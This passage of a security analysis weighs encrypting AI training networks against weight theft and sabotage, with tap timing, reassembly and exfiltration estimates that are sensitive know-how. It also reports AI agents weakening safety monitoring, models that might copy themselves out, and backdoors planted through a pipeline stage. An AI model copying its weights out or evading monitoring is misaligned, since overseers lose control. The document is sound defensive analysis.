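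The draft would also restrict training across several sites. Each weight enclave has to stay within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a company needs to move more data than an enclave's outgoing limit allows, it has to carry the data on encrypted physical media. These rules would probably make Microsoft's current plan to train models jointly in Wisconsin and Atlanta impossible. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may make such training infeasible. They speculate that some forms of training could synchronize gradients once a day by moving storage devices between sites. They also list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can be secured well enough, even with several encryption devices in a row.

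No company has to follow the draft, which is version 0.1 and likely to change considerably. Existing hardware doesn't fully meet it. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on protected hardware in the server's processor to isolate their memory, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control that isolation itself. But the draft shows how one group of specialists, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, understands SL5. The group considered the best available physical protection and still wanted encryption between accelerators.

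### A secure data center for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that is also meant to reach SL5 but would only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the protocols between these parts. The researchers say companies could build such a facility today with proven technology, whereas the 2024 report considered SL5 out of reach.

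This doesn't mean SL5 training is practical. An inference system can load its weights once and keep them in place, while a sharded training job sends updated weights across the fabric at every step. Collective operations also require every accelerator to send and receive, so data diodes could control what enters and leaves a training cluster but could not replace the fabric inside it.

The design also depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who train new models change their software constantly, so they would find these limits much harder to accept.

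### What the laboratories have committed to

Several AI companies have published frameworks that require stronger security as their models become more dangerous. In 2024, RAND observed that these frameworks often named the attackers a company wanted to stop but didn't yet contain concrete security plans.

Anthropic has mostly defined its security commitments by the type of attacker they are meant to stop. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections aimed at threats such as criminal groups, which correspond roughly to OC3. The protections did not aim to cover state operations that specifically targeted the company. They included limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights, similar to the output limits in RAND's benchmarks.

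Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND report, wrote in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the other two companies had made weaker commitments. Google DeepMind planned to protect models at SL2 if they could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

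Of these three positions, only Google DeepMind's depends directly on how one reads the SL2 rule. The strict reading would require the company to encrypt weights that cross its training networks, possibly including the ICI links between its TPUs, while the lenient reading would require only a guarded data center. Anthropic could decide that the attackers it chose to defend against are unlikely to reach the fabric, and leave it unencrypted without breaking its commitment. OpenAI had no specific commitment that an unencrypted fabric could break.

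Nevo gives two economic reasons why companies may invest too little in security. A company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it may fall behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. Both reasons apply to the fabric. The operator pays for new network cards and may lose training time, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

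There is little public information about which levels the companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk on May 30, 2025 about protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were at a much lower level. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and knows many of the people involved, but this was her own estimate, and it is now 18 months old.

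If the estimate was right and some of those laboratories were sending weights over plaintext fabrics, Thiergart was probably applying the lenient reading, perhaps without considering the fabric. She also said that some laboratories still kept weights on their researchers' laptops, which SL2 clearly prohibits. Such a laboratory should probably take the weights off those laptops before it encrypts its fabric.

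## Which attackers an unencrypted fabric leaves unaddressed

Encrypting a training fabric mainly stops attackers who can reach its cables or switches but not its servers. Anyone who controls a server can read the data there even if the network is encrypted, unless confidential computing protects it. Leaving the fabric unencrypted therefore matters most when the attacker is a technician with a network tap, an intruder who has compromised a switch, or a state intelligence service that can get people or equipment into the data hall. How much these attackers gain depends partly on how quickly they could record a whole model.

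### How fast a tap could record a model

A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A 400 Gb/s link carries at most 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it would need 40 seconds to carry the whole model. A training server often has eight such links, which together could carry it in 5 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025), which describes an RDMA library for language models, reports reaching 378 Gb/s for large writes on a 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 card. At that rate, eight links would take 5.3 seconds.

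In an actual training step, the weights arrive more slowly because the server fetches one layer at a time and computes in between. If the server splits its traffic evenly, a tap on one of the eight links would record about an eighth of the weights, or 250 gigabytes, in each forward pass. To get the rest, the attacker could tap the other seven links as well, or move one tap from link to link, since the weights cross the fabric again at every step.

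A single tap could record nearly all of a model's weights on a fabric that spreads packets over many paths, as MRC does. Suppose each weight has a 1% chance of crossing a particular cable between two switches at each training step. After 100 steps, a tap on that cable would have recorded about 63% of the weights at least once (1 − 0.99^100). After 500 steps, it would have recorded more than 99%. At 10 seconds per step, that takes less than an hour and a half.

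Reinforcement learning, which many developers use in the last stages of training, creates another opportunity to capture weights. One group of accelerators trains the model while a second group runs the latest version to produce practice answers. After each update, the first group sends the new weights to the second. The *fabric-lib* system does this for trillion-parameter models in 1.3 seconds, from 256 training GPUs to 128 others, after converting the weights to a more compact format. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that sends updated weights over RDMA to every copy of the model in the second group. A recording of this traffic would contain a nearly finished model, which is worth more than a snapshot from early in training. The transfers can also put complete weights on the fabric of an operator that otherwise keeps them inside each rack.

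### Reassembling the model and getting it out

To rebuild a working model from recorded packets, the attacker has to separate the weights from the gradients and activations, put them in order and work out which layer each piece belongs to. RDMA's readable headers help because they include connection numbers, sequence numbers and memory addresses. Training software also tends to send the same layers in the same order at every step.

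Research on finished models suggests that reassembly is feasible. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that AI software stores weights in large, regular blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so raw data from a GPU's memory, or from the connection between processor and GPU, can be enough to work out the layers and their weights. The paper cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed neural networks exactly from such traffic. Training is a harder target because the weights keep changing, although late in a run they change very little.

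The way the operator splits the model may be a bigger obstacle. If pipeline parallelism divides the model into 16 stages, each server fetches the weights of only one stage, so an attacker who taps servers needs to tap one in every stage. In a mixture-of-experts model, the operator may keep each expert on particular accelerators and send the data to them. Other servers then receive an expert's weights only if they store a share of those weights or hold another copy of the expert.

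Recording also takes specialized equipment. Optical links at 400 Gb/s often use four fibers in each direction, so the attacker has to split all four and decode the signals. A fast solid-state drive can write perhaps 10 gigabytes per second, a fifth of the link's full speed. To keep up, the attacker has to use several drives or discard unneeded packets before writing. Capacity is less of a problem, because 2 terabytes fits on a single drive.

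An attacker would need about 4.4 hours to send a 2-terabyte model out through a 1 Gb/s management port. RAND's suggested SL4 output limit of 5% of the model a year would prevent this, because at 100 gigabytes a year the whole model would take 20 years. The limit doesn't cover traffic inside the protected area, where one fabric link carries 100 gigabytes in 2 seconds. It also doesn't apply to a recorder that someone carries out by hand, so the operator has to rely on searches and escorts to stop that.

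### Remote intruders and other tenants

An intruder who has broken into a company's office network but can't reach the fabric gains nothing directly from its plaintext, so encrypting the fabric makes no difference. Stored copies of the weights are an easier target. RAND warns about copies that get less protection than the main one, such as old checkpoints and temporary files that a researcher forgot to delete.

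Another tenant of the same cluster also can't see a customer's traffic as long as the isolation between customers works, because switches deliver packets only to their destinations. Unencrypted traffic can be exposed if the operator makes a mistake, such as putting two customers in one partition. Gao and colleagues say that shared network infrastructure is often misconfigured, and give this as a reason to encrypt data-center traffic.

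Link encryption doesn't protect against such mistakes. The ports would decrypt a misdirected packet for the wrong customer and encrypt that customer's forged packets like any others. End-to-end encryption would work if each customer had separate keys, because the wrong recipient couldn't read a misdirected packet and the intended recipient would reject a forged one. It would still leave the scale-up links exposed. Jain and colleagues count another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network as a possible attacker.

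### Someone who controls a training server

An attacker with full control of a training server can copy the weights from GPU memory. Neither kind of fabric encryption prevents this, because the network card has already decrypted the data. An operator with poorly protected servers should secure them before encrypting the fabric.

Confidential computing can protect the weights from an attacker who controls the server's main software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's version is designed to protect against an attacker who controls the operating system and startup firmware and can read or alter traffic between the processor and the GPU. But the design treats the protected virtual machine in which the training program runs as trusted, so anyone who takes over that virtual machine, for example with a researcher's stolen account, can still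 read the weights.

Insiders who have permission to read the weights can leak them without attacking the network. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees full access and is 98% confident in each of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Reducing the number of people with access would help much more against this risk than encrypting the fabric.

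The draft SL5 standard also treats AI models as possible insiders. Thiergart and colleagues write that misaligned or compromised models may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. They expect many defenses against states to work against such models too, but the draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, and Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. An agent that gained control of a training server could read the weights there as easily as a human intruder.

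### Someone who controls a switch or the subnet manager

Link encryption does not protect against an attacker inside a switch. End-to-end encryption hides the data from that attacker, who can still stall training by dropping packets.

State attackers already copy traffic this way on other networks. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued by NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies from 12 other countries, describes attackers who broke into network devices and, in some cases, turned on traffic mirroring. They also set up tunnels that could carry data out disguised as normal traffic. They had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws, and the agencies had not seen them use previously unknown ones.

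Their main targets were telecommunications routers, many of which are reachable from the internet. A fabric switch on an isolated management network should be much harder to reach, and timely software updates would block many of the known ways to break in.

An attacker who controls the subnet manager can redraw partitions or send traffic through a switch that the attacker also controls. Controlling the subnet manager doesn't reveal the weights directly, because they don't pass through it. End-to-end encryption would keep the redirected data secret, but the attacker could still shut down the network.

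### A technician in the hall

A technician who taps a cable gets nothing useful if the operator uses either kind of encryption. Cable tapping is the clearest case for encrypting a fabric, because the attacker needs only a few minutes with the cable and a plausible reason to be there.

But a technician who can reach the cables can often reach the servers too. RAND says that physical access to a machine usually leads to access to its data, even if encrypted, because the attacker can install a device that waits for a legitimate user to log in. In one of its examples, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that lets someone control a computer remotely.

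A more skilled attacker could record the data inside the server, on its way from the GPU to the network card, before the card encrypts it. However, the attacker would probably have to open the server and interrupt its work, which the operator is more likely to notice than an optical splitter. Locked racks and alarms on the server cases would make this attack harder.

### Suppliers of tampered equipment

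An attacker can also tamper with equipment before the operator installs it. The protection that encryption then offers depends on which part the attacker has changed:

- A tampered optical transceiver sees only ciphertext if the switch or network card encrypts the data first. This doesn't work for transceivers that do the MACsec encryption themselves, because they receive plaintext.
- A tampered switch can read the data under link encryption but not under end-to-end encryption.
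- A tampered network card can read the data under both, because it does the encrypting and holds the keys.

Only encryption on the accelerator, which the SL5 draft requires, would protect the data from a compromised network card. Even that would not protect the data if the accelerator itself were compromised. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

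Attackers have worked through suppliers before. RAND describes how the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read secret information that dozens of countries had encrypted with its products.

The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, worked through software updates. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, the attackers placed backdoors in 18,000 organizations that installed the company's updates, then chose more than 200 for further attacks. They had an estimated 14 months of undetected access. Switches and network cards also receive software updates from their manufacturers, so inspecting the hardware on delivery isn't enough to rule out backdoors.

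The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. A large fabric has tens of thousands of transceivers, so an operator would probably have to test a sample of them. The draft also requires links between facilities to use two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that one bad supplier can't expose the data. It has no similar rule for the network cards or accelerators inside a hall, where using two suppliers would be much harder.

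A tampered device still has to get the data out. A switch could try to send it over the management network, but a transceiver usually has no connection outside the fabric, so someone might have to collect the transceiver later. That is easy to arrange if a contractor takes away failed parts.

### A state service with physical access

A state intelligence service can combine all these methods. It might recruit a technician, supply a modified switch and use a remote intrusion to send out the data. If the fabric carries plaintext, the service may not need to attack a server.

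End-to-end encryption would remove the options that are hardest to detect, taps and compromised switches. The service could still record the ciphertext and try to break the key exchange later, but the model would lose value in the meantime. Otherwise, the service would have to attack the endpoints.

Confidential computing makes that harder but doesn't rule it out. According to Jain and colleagues, weights are stored as plaintext in a GPU's memory even in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Gu and colleagues say that NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the memory. They consider these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A service with a budget of $1 billion could afford to destroy many GPUs while practicing, so the SL5 draft also calls for tamper protection on the accelerators' processing cores and memory.

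Encryption doesn't protect a company from a government that can force it to hand over the keys. RAND warns that companies are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. It also cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, in which soldiers broke into data centers across the country.

The table matches each attacker with the RAND classes most likely to attempt the attack. The matches are rough estimates because RAND assesses wiretapping in general, not taps on training fabrics.

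| Attacker | RAND class | What plaintext gives them | Effect of link encryption | Effect of end-to-end encryption | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder without fabric access | OC1 to OC3 | Nothing directly | None | None | Stored copies, and ways into servers and switches |
| Another tenant | OC2 to OC3 | Nothing unless isolation fails | None | Hides misdirected data and blocks forgeries | Scale-up links |
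| Someone who controls a training server | OC3 and above | Little they don't already have | None | None | Everything on the server, unless confidential computing protects it |
| Someone who controls a switch or the subnet manager | OC3 and above | The data crossing switches they control | None | Hides the data | Traffic patterns and disruption |
| Technician on site | OC3 and above | The data on a tapped cable | Hides the data | Hides the data | Physical access to servers |
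| Supplier of tampered equipment | OC4 to OC5 | The data that passes through the part | Usually protects against bad transceivers | Also protects against bad switches | Network cards and accelerators |
| State service with physical access | OC4 to OC5 | The data on any cable or switch it reaches | Protects the cables | Protects the cables and switches | Servers, chips, insiders and legal or military force |

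### Changing the traffic instead of reading it

An attacker who wants to sabotage a model instead of stealing it has to change packets or insert new ones, and RDMA's built-in protections against this are weak. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers inside the network or on one of its servers could get around the security mechanisms of InfiniBand and RoCE. They could impersonate a legitimate sender, gain unauthorized access to memory and disrupt service.

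*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) later showed that an ordinary user without administrator rights could insert packets into any RDMA connection on the same server's network card. The attack also worked on native InfiniBand, where experts had considered forgery impossible. It worked mainly because the cards did not check whether a new connection imitated an existing one, and because packets did not identify the exact connection they came from.

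These attacks are less of a threat to a large training job that has its servers to itself, because no other ordinary users share the network cards. *NeVerMore* also focuses on storage systems, not training. But it assumes that the attacker can't listen to the network and has to guess the details of a connection. An attacker with a tap on a plaintext fabric can read them.

An attacker with access to one cable could take control of a server by forging or altering a packet. In their 2020 paper on sRDMA, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warn that if the packet changes program code in another machine's memory, the attacker can run software on that machine.

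An attacker could also change the training data in transit. Research on decentralized training, where participants may not trust one another, suggests what this might achieve. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who controlled one intermediate stage of a pipeline planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after the researchers gave the finished model further safety training. *SENTINEL* (2026) reports, from experiments with a small language model and 128 workers, that altered activations can threaten pipeline training as much as altered gradients.

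Those attackers controlled a participant in the training and could run their own software on its part of the model. Doing the same from a cable or switch would be much harder, because the attacker would have to calculate useful changes and insert them at network speed. Random changes are easier but more likely to crash the job or show up as a jump in the model's error. A switch that adds up gradients would be a better place for sabotage, since every server uses the total it sends back.

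Authentication tags and counters would stop much of this even without encryption, if the network cards at both ends create and check them. Tags on each link would protect only the cables, because a compromised switch could change the data and create a valid tag for the next link.

Authentication alone would not stop every attack. According to the *NeVerMore* paper, IPsec between servers stops forgeries from a remote machine but not from another user of the same server, because both users' packets go through the same protected connection. A compromised training server could also send false gradients with valid authentication tags. Tags also don't guarantee that the network keeps working. *LoRDMA*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a denial-of-service attack on the mechanisms that control traffic in RDMA networks. Authentication alone is a reasonable choice only for an operator that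 worries about sabotage but not about theft.

### Known thefts

There appears to be no publicly known case of someone stealing a model through a training fabric. In 2024, RAND counted one known leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both models leaked after the companies had shared the weights with outsiders, so encrypting a training fabric would have prevented neither leak.

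This lack of known cases is some evidence that attackers have had easier ways to get weights, such as stolen passwords and stored copies. It is weaker evidence that nobody has tried. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A passive tap also leaves no entry in a server's logs, and Xing and Hsu point out that RDMA systems cannot produce the audit trails investigators would need after an attack. A company could therefore have a model stolen this way and never find out how, or even that it had happened.
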